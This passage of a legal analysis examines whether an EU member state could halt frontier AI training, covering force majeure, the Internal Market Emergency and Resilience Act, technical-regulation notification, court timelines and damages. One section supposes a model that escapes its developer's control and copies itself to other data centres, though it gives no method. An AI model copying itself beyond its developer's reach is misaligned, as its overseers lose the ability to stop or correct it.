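In *Commission v Hungary* (C-808/18, 2020), Hungary relied on Article 72 to declare a crisis caused by mass immigration and apply special asylum procedures. According to Bellenghi, the Court rejected the argument because the EU legislature had already taken into account member states' responsibilities for law and order and internal security. The asylum laws included exceptions for people who threatened national security and for unexpectedly large numbers of applicants. In *M.A.* (C-72/22 PPU, 2022), Lithuania had declared a state of emergency because of a mass arrival of migrants. The Court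 held that the declaration did not allow exceptions beyond those in the EU directive on asylum procedures.

A developer would cite these cases if the government relied on the AI Act's national security clause. The government could answer that the asylum laws gave states usable exceptions, while the AI Act gives them none for general-purpose models. This is a real difference, but *AGET Iraklis* suggests that the lack of an exception would not be enough for the government to win.

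### The narrow room for *force majeure*

*UFC* also sets out what a state must prove to rely on *force majeure*. The event must be abnormal, unforeseeable and outside the state's control, and the state must have been unable to avoid the consequences despite all due diligence. The state need not show that compliance was absolutely impossible, but it can rely on *force majeure* only for as long as it needs to resolve the difficulty.

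Ireland tried this defence after two asylum seekers had to sleep on the streets in 2023 because its reception centres were full. Agence Europe's *Ireland had no valid excuse in 2023* reports that the authorities admitted breaching EU law but blamed a massive influx of people after the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland still had individual temporary housing available. The Irish Times' *Ireland can't use housing shortfalls as excuse for failing to accommodate* (2025) quotes Advocate General Laila Medina, who also advised the Court in *UFC*, as finding "a clear and unequivocal obligation" to provide housing.

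But *Opinion of Advocate General Medina* (2025) did not rule out *force majeure* altogether. According to Bellenghi, Medina accepted that a state may rely on it in circumstances the legislature clearly did not consider when deciding whether to include an emergency clause. Her examples were natural disasters and war, which she thought the exceptions in the directive on reception conditions were clearly not meant to cover.

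The Court neither adopted nor rejected this reasoning. It reformulated the Irish court's question so that it did not have to address *force majeure*, and held that a sudden influx of applicants could not justify going beyond the directive's own exceptions. Medina's opinion therefore offers a possible argument but not a settled rule. Bellenghi adds that a broadly worded emergency clause leaves little room for that argument. If the law has no such clause, the state must show, for example from the drafting history, that the legislature did not mean its silence to cover the event.

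### Whether a runaway AI project could qualify

Suppose a model still in training has escaped its developer's control and is copying itself to other data centres. A member state's government stops all training at the affected sites, and a court finds that the AI Act would normally prevent the government from doing so. The government then argues that the EU legislature plainly did not consider such an event.

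The developer could point to recital 110 of the Act, which lists risks that general-purpose models may pose, including problems of control, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. This would make it hard to claim that the legislature had not considered the risk of a model escaping human control.

The government's best reply is that a legislature can know about a danger without making rules for the moment it occurs. The legislators who wrote the asylum directive knew about war, yet Medina thought that its exceptions did not cover war. The AI Act contains safety obligations, corrective powers for the Commission and a duty to report serious incidents, but no procedure for stopping a model that spreads between data centres within hours. On this view, the legislature made rules to prevent such an accident but left the emergency response to others. The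 argument is plausible for the first days of an actual incident, but much weaker for a halt meant to prevent a future one, because the Act's safety obligations are there to prevent incidents.

The other conditions also create difficulties. A government that had warned about runaway AI for months would struggle to argue that the event was unforeseeable, particularly after the incidents of 2026. It would also have to show that it had used its existing powers, for example by inspecting the developer and alerting the Commission. An order limited to the affected clusters would be more likely to be upheld than a national halt, and it would have to end once engineers had removed the copies.

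A government would need to argue that an emergency suspends EU law only if EU legislation pre-empted the halt. Against the Treaty freedoms it can rely on public security, which does not require the event to be unforeseeable. An emergency also helps a government more when it is argued within an existing exception. In *NORDIC INFO*, the pandemic travel case, the rules on internal border controls did not then expressly mention public health. Bellenghi notes that the Court nevertheless accepted that an emergency as serious as COVID-19 could threaten public policy or internal security. A Dutch government would do better to argue that a runaway model threatens public security than that it suspends EU law.

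### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

Since 29 May 2026, a national halt could also be subject to EU rules written for emergencies. The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2747, in response to the pandemic, when member states closed borders and banned exports to each other without coordination. The Act gives states no new grounds for restricting free movement. It would affect a halt mainly by limiting what a state may do while the EU's internal market emergency mode is active.

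The Act defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event, natural or man-made, of extraordinary nature and scale. The event must actually or potentially have a severe negative impact on the internal market, and must disrupt free movement or supply chains. The preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example. The emergency mode is for crises that severely disrupt free movement, or that severely disrupt supply chains when states have reacted or are likely to react with diverging measures. It works as follows:

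1. The Commission considers the opinion of a board of member state representatives and proposes activation to the Council.
2. The Commission and the Council assess, on concrete and reliable evidence, whether the crisis creates obstacles to free movement that affect at least one vital sector of society or the economy.
3. The Council can activate the mode for up to six months and adopt a list of "crisis-relevant" goods and services, meaning those that are essential for responding to the crisis.
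4. The Council can extend the mode by up to six months at a time, again on a proposal from the Commission.

Because the Act does not specify a voting rule, Moberg concludes that the Council decides by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour, so the Netherlands could not veto the activation.

### What a state may not do in emergency mode

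Article 20 repeats that national emergency measures must comply with EU law and that states must remove them once they are no longer justified or proportionate. It also requires governments to inform the people and companies affected before a restriction takes effect. Even a few hours' notice might be too long for a government trying to stop a developer from sending its checkpoint abroad overnight.

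Article 21 prohibits some measures outright. They include:

- measures without a time limit;
- bans on exporting crisis-relevant goods or services to other member states;
- other restrictions on cross-border services that cause shortages of crisis-relevant goods and services or disrupt their supply chains;
- discrimination based on nationality or the location of a company's seat;
- bans on workers and service providers travelling to a workplace in another member state, if they could travel freely within the halting state.

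Article 22 adds no further prohibitions. It lets the Commission provide forms and digital tools that help people with travel rights prove their status.

The Act does not apply to semiconductors, electricity, financial services or defence products. AI processors are semiconductors, so a Dutch ban on sending them to Finland would probably fall outside Article 21, though the Treaty's rules on goods would still apply. The Act does not exclude computing services, so it could cover server rental.

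Under Article 2(6), the Act is without prejudice to states' responsibility for national security and their power to maintain law and order. The government would rely on this clause, and the developer would cite the asylum cases, in which similar wording did not exempt Hungary or Lithuania from EU legislation. The Act's clause goes further by adding that national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", but the Court would still have to decide whether an order to a private company falls within the clause.

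### Moberg's two concerns

Moberg argues that the Act narrows the Treaty's exceptions. Once the Council activates the emergency mode, a state can no longer take some measures it could otherwise have justified on grounds such as public security. Moberg suggests that the EU may have pre-empted national emergency exceptions in this field, and points out that EU law would take precedence even over a state of emergency declared under a national constitution.

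The preamble supports a limited version of this argument. It describes the prohibited measures as manifestly disproportionate and says courts should assess them under the Act rather than the Treaty. For all other measures, it refers back to the Treaty and existing legislation. A member state could therefore still rely on public security to justify a time-limited halt that avoided the prohibitions in Article 21. The Act also could not take away Article 347, because a regulation ranks below the Treaty.

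Moberg's other concern is the wording of Articles 20 and 21, which apply to national measures taken in response to an internal market emergency. During the pandemic, uncoordinated national measures caused the market disruption. Moberg asks how the same measure can both cause an emergency and respond to it. If it cannot, the Act would not cover the restrictions that prompted its adoption. Moberg has no doubt that the legislature meant to cover them and thinks a dispute is not very likely, but finds that the text leaves room for one.

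### A halt that interrupts computing services

A halt limited to training would seldom trigger the emergency mode. Customers in other member states could still use finished models, and a late delivery to a Spanish hospital is not a severe disruption of the internal market. A broader order could cause such a disruption. If the Dutch government switched off every large cluster in the country because it feared that a runaway model had spread to them, companies across Europe might lose the servers that run their payment or medical systems.

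The Council might then activate the mode and list cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service. The Netherlands could not reserve its remaining servers for Dutch customers, and any new shutdown order would need an end date. Training a new frontier model would probably not be on the list, because it would rarely be essential to the response. One exception might be a model meant to repair the software flaws behind the crisis. A Dutch ban on renting Finnish servers for training might fall outside the rule on shortages, because it would leave more Finnish capacity for hospitals and banks. The Treaty and the Services Directive would still restrict such a ban.

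The government could use Moberg's ambiguity to argue that it had responded to a runaway model, and that the market emergency came later, as a result of the shutdown. It could add that Article 21 forbids states from introducing certain measures during the emergency mode, but its order was already in force when the Council acted. The developer would answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the Act, and that each extension of the order introduces a new measure. Even if the government won this argument, it would still have to show that the shutdown was proportionate under the ordinary free movement rules.

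## Notification, legal challenge and how long a halt would stand

A halt with a good public security case can still fail if the government skips a required step in adopting it. A statute that stops all training above a certain size may have to wait three months while the Commission and the other member states examine the draft. An order to a single developer can usually take effect the same day.

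### When a government must notify a draft

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires member states to send the Commission any draft "technical regulation" and explain why they need it. The term covers product standards and rules on online services, including bans on providing or using those services. The directive defines an online service in the same terms as the E-Commerce Directive.

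A developer that trains its own model does not provide a service to anyone during the run, so a halt on that activity alone might not need notification. Renting out servers over the internet meets the directive's definition of a service, so a law that forbade data centres to rent out servers for large training runs probably would. The directive exempts rules that affect online services only in an "implicit or incidental manner", and the government could argue that a general ban on training affects server rental only in this way. That argument would be weak if the law imposed duties on cloud providers, which inspectors might need in order to enforce the ban.

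The government could not avoid the duty to notify by citing its security aims. In *Bic Benelux* (C-13/96, 1997), listed in the European Commission's *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535*, the Court held that a state's reasons for adopting a measure do not affect whether it is a technical regulation.

The developer might also argue that the halt bans the use of a product, its processors. In *Lindberg* (C-267/03, 2005), a case about Swedish gaming machines, the Court held that a measure is a ban on use only if it leaves no more than a marginal use for the product. AI processors have other uses, so this argument would probably fail. If a court instead treated the model as a product, the halt would be a ban on manufacture. The directive requires states to notify such bans, but exempts them from the waiting period if they do not impede the free movement of products.

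### The three-month standstill

The government may not adopt a notified draft until three months after the Commission receives it. For rules on services, this standstill lasts four months if the Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion that the draft may obstruct free movement. It lasts 12 months if the Commission announces that the draft concerns a matter covered by an EU proposal already submitted to Parliament and the Council. A Dutch ban on data exports could face the 12-month standstill, because the Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the existing ban on data localisation.

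If the government makes the draft significantly stricter after notifying it, it must notify the draft again. If it notified a halt on training runs above 10^26 operations and then lowered the threshold to 10^25, it would probably have to wait another three months.

Notification also warns developers, because the draft is public unless the government asks for confidentiality and gives reasons. Even a confidential draft goes to the other 26 governments, some of which might want to host the training. A developer that read the draft on the first day could complete a 90-day run before the standstill ended, or use the time to copy its data abroad.

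The directive's urgency procedure removes the standstill when "serious and unforeseeable circumstances" relating to public health or safety (or, for rules on services, public policy) force a government to act so quickly that consultation is impossible. The government must still notify the measure and justify the urgency, and the Commission can act against misuse. A government responding to an AI-enabled attack on hospitals the previous week would have a good case. One that had long warned about frontier AI would struggle to show that the circumstances were unforeseeable, as it would with *force majeure*.

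### What happens if the government does not notify

The directive sets no penalty for failing to notify, but the Court of Justice of the European Communities established one in *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), C-194/94. CIA Security sold a burglar alarm in Belgium. Two competitors asked a court in Liège to stop the sales, partly because the alarm lacked the approval that a Belgian decree required. Belgium had not notified the decree. The Court held that individuals can rely on the duty to notify and that national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state has failed to notify.

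*Unilever Italia* (C-443/98, 2000) extended this to a contract dispute between two companies. A buyer refused to pay for olive oil because the labels did not comply with an Italian law. Italy had notified the law but adopted it during the standstill, so the Court held that the Italian judge must disregard it. By the same reasoning, a data centre owner that shut down the developer's servers could not defend a breach of contract claim by relying on an un-notified halt.

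A breach of the notification rules would be the developer's simplest argument against a statute. The developer would only have to show that the law was a technical regulation and that the government had not notified it or had adopted it too early. It would not have to dispute the danger of AI or the proportionality of the halt. Since even a well-justified halt would fail on this ground, a cautious government would notify any general law that might count as a technical regulation.

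The Services Directive imposes a milder notification duty. A state must notify certain new requirements, such as limits on the number or location of providers, and requirements it imposes on visiting providers from other member states. Notification does not delay the law. The Commission has three months to examine a requirement in the first group and can ask the state to withdraw it. The directive does not expressly require courts to disapply a requirement that the state failed to notify.

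### Why an order to one company may escape the duty

Directive 2015/1535 defines a rule on services as "a requirement of a general nature". An order for one developer to stop one training run is not general, so the government probably does not have to notify it. The Court does not appear to have ruled on such an order.

The law authorising the order may not need to be notified either. In *CIA Security* the Court held that a provision is not a technical regulation if it only enables the authorities to adopt binding rules later and has no legal effect on individuals by itself. The Netherlands might therefore not have to wait three months before passing a law that lets a minister suspend training after specified incidents. A law that required every developer to obtain a permit would be different, because it would bind them from the start. If the minister sent identical orders to all developers,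 a court might also decide that they amounted to a general rule.

The E-Commerce Directive's separate duty to notify does cover an individual order against a finished model from Finland. In *Airbnb Ireland* (C-390/18, 2019), the Court held that a state that fails to notify a restriction cannot enforce it against a provider.

A government could stop a dangerous training run with an individual order while it notified a general law. A 60-day order would expire before the three-month standstill ended, so the government would have to renew it at least once.

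### How the developer could challenge the halt

In the Netherlands, a developer can challenge an individual order by objecting to the authority that issued it, then appealing to an administrative court. Once it has filed the objection, it can ask that court to suspend the order. If a statute imposed the halt, the developer would instead have to sue the state in a civil court, where it could also request an urgent ruling.

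EU law guarantees that interim relief is available. In *Factortame* (C-213/89, 1990), a British statute prevented companies with mainly Spanish owners from registering their fishing boats in the United Kingdom. English law did not allow judges to suspend an act of parliament or grant an interim injunction against the government. The Court held that a national court must set aside a national rule that is the only obstacle to interim relief. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, suspended the relevant parts of the statute a few weeks later, more than a year after it had referred the question.

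*Factortame* does not entitle a developer to interim relief in every case. In urgent proceedings, a Dutch civil judge usually suspends a statute only if it is clearly unlawful, and the legality of a halt would be very uncertain. The failure to notify is probably the developer's best ground for suspension. An administrative judge has more freedom to weigh the competing interests and could suspend an individual order or let training resume under conditions. But administrative judges rarely treat a purely financial loss as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival, and a large developer could seldom show that a 60-day pause would bankrupt it.

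The developer could also complain to SOLVIT, a free service run by a network of national offices that handles breaches of single market law by public authorities. According to the European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36* (2021), SOLVIT aims to solve problems within ten weeks and resolved 90% of its cases in 2018. It cannot overrule a minister, so it would be more useful for a misunderstanding about permits than for a halt based on national security.

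### How long the Court of Justice takes

Any Dutch court can itself disapply the halt. If the meaning of EU law is unclear, the court can refer questions to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance normally must do so. The halt stays in force while the Court of Justice considers the questions, unless the Dutch court suspends it.

References to the Court of Justice of the European Union took 16.9 months on average in 2025, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The expedited procedure took 7.4 months on average, but the Court granted only four requests for it that year and refused 26. The urgent procedure, which took 3.4 months, covers only matters such as asylum, borders and judicial cooperation, so a dispute over a halt would not normally qualify.

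The average time for ordinary references has changed little since 2021, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) reports that pending cases of all kinds rose from 1,207 to 1,322 during 2025. A dispute filed in 2027 could therefore take longer.

### Damages

A developer that won too late to save its training run could claim damages. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (C-46/93, 1996), a brewery in Alsace claimed 1.8 million Deutschmarks because German beer purity rules had kept its beer out of Germany. The Court held that a state must pay for harm caused by a breach of EU law, even if its parliament committed the breach, on three conditions:

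- the rule gives rights to individuals;
- the breach is sufficiently serious;
- the breach directly caused the loss.

The Treaty freedoms meet the first condition. The second would be the hardest to meet if a statute imposed the halt, because a breach is sufficiently serious only if the state manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. Judges consider how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable. The first government to order a halt could argue that it misjudged an open question in good faith. It would lose that excuse if it kept the halt in force after the Court had found it unlawful.

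The developer would have a better chance of compensation if the halt were an individual order. EU law allows national liability rules to be more generous than its own, and in the Netherlands the state is normally at fault if a court annuls its decision. The developer would still have to prove its loss. The profit lost by releasing a model two months late is harder to calculate than the rent for 8,000 idle processors.

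Damages claims can also take many years. The German courts finally rejected the brewery's claim in 1996, about 15 years after it stopped exporting to Germany. The British government settled with the Spanish boat owners for about £55 million in 2000, 12 years after the statute.

### A case brought by the Commission

The Commission can bring its own case against a halt, known as an infringement procedure, under Article 258 TFEU. It proceeds as follows:

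1. The Commission sends the government a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply.
2. If the reply does not satisfy it, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, usually with two months to comply.
3. If the government does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice.
4. If the Court finds a breach, the government must end it. Under Article 260, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for financial penalties if the government does not.

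The usual deadlines for the first two steps add up to four months, but most cases take far longer. Cases open on 1 December 2025 had lasted 44.5 months on average, according to the European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard. The Commission aims to close a case or send it to the Court within 36 months. States then take another 64 months on average to comply with the Court's single market judgments.

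A developer can complain to the Commission but cannot force it to act, and the European Court of Auditors (2024) found that assessing complaints takes more than a year. Eunews (2026) reports that the Commission opened 552 procedures in 2025 and referred 71 cases to the Court. Governments settle most disputes before they reach the Court, although the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* criticises the Commission's reluctance to go to court even over clear and persistent breaches.

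The Commission usually wins when it goes to court. The Court's statistics for 2025 show 38 judgments against member states and four dismissals. But the Court's ruling against Hungary's fee on building materials came four and a half years after Hungary introduced the fee. An individual emergency order to a developer would expire long before such a ruling, so the Commission has more reason to use this procedure against a statute. The faster route under Article 348 is open only if the government relies on Article 346 or 347.

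### Interim orders and the Turów mine

The Court can act much faster by ordering interim measures once someone has brought a case. During the *Factortame* dispute, the Commission sued the United Kingdom in August 1989, and in October the Court's president ordered the government to suspend the nationality rules for owners from other member states.

The Turów case (C-121/21 R) shows how far such orders can go. Turów is an open-cast lignite mine in Poland, close to the Czech border. Poland had extended the mine's permit by six years without assessing the environmental impact, and the Czech Republic feared the mine would harm its groundwater. It sued under Article 259 TFEU, which allows one member state to sue another after referring the matter to the Commission. This was only the ninth such case in the Court's history.

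| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2020 | The Czech Republic refers the matter to the Commission |
| 17 December 2020 | The Commission issues a reasoned opinion |
| 26 February 2021 | The Czech Republic sues Poland |
| 21 May 2021 | The Court's vice-president orders Poland to stop mining immediately |
| 7 June 2021 | The Czech Republic asks for a penalty because mining continues |
| 20 September 2021 | The vice-president orders Poland to pay €500,000 a day |
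| 3 February 2022 | The two countries settle |

Poland neither stopped mining nor paid, so the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from EU money due to Poland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026), the settlement did not cancel the penalties already due. The case shows that the Court can impose daily fines before it rules on the dispute, and that a government can still carry on if it is willing to bear the cost.

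The reasons for the first order would help a state that halts AI training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021), the applicant must have a plausible legal case and show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge then weighs the competing interests. Damage to health and the environment is usually irreversible, while money can generally compensate for lost jobs and investments.

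If the Commission asked the Court to suspend a Dutch halt, it would mostly cite financial losses, while the government would cite a danger to human life. If the government had good evidence, it would probably defeat that request. The Commission would have a stronger case if the halt cut off a service that hospitals in other member states needed.

Another member state might also sue. Finland would have little reason to challenge a halt that brought training to its data centres, but a state whose companies depended on the interrupted Dutch run would have more reason to do so.

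### The legal timeline beside a training run

The table compares these periods with a training run of 90 days:

| Period | Length | Number of 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a well-prepared run to free servers abroad | about a week | 0.1 |
| Sample individual order | 60 days | 0.7 |
| Turów, from lawsuit to interim order | 84 days | 0.9 |
| Standstill for a draft law | 3 months | 1 |
| Expedited reference | 7.4 months | 2.5 |
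| Ordinary reference | 16.9 months | 5.7 |
| Single market infringement case | 44.5 months | 15 |

Suppose the Dutch government notifies a general halt on 1 February 2027. The developer starts a 90-day run the same day and finishes it on 2 May. Another member state issues a detailed opinion, so the standstill lasts until 1 June, when parliament adopts the law and it takes effect. The developer sues at once but gets no interim relief. On 1 September the Dutch court refers questions to the Court of Justice, which answers them at the end of January 2029. The Dutch court rules two months later.

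If the court finds the halt unlawful, the law will already have applied for 22 months, long enough for seven 90-day training runs. With the expedited procedure, the halt would still have lasted about a year. In either case, the developer would have missed every run it had planned for Amsterdam during the halt.

Suppose the halt is lawful, but the developer moves to Finland when the halt takes effect. It starts its next run there on 8 June 2027 and finishes on 6 September, five days after the Dutch court sends its questions to the Court of Justice. By the time the government won the case, the model would have been on sale for more than a year.

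An individual order works on a shorter timescale. Suppose the minister stops a run on 8,000 processors for 60 days from 1 March, when the run has six weeks left and would otherwise end on 12 April. If the developer resumes it a week later on 8,000 similar processors in Finland, it finishes on 19 April, 11 days before the order expires. Even if the order is lawful, it has delayed the model by one week.

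If the developer finds only 2,000 processors, it can train in Finland at a quarter of the speed until 30 April, then return to Amsterdam and finish around 29 May. In that case the order delays the model by about 47 days.

If the developer stays in Amsterdam instead and a judge suspends the order after four weeks, the developer loses those four weeks. If the judge refuses, the order will almost certainly expire before any court decides whether it was lawful. A later judgment could still lead to damages and limit what the minister may order next time.
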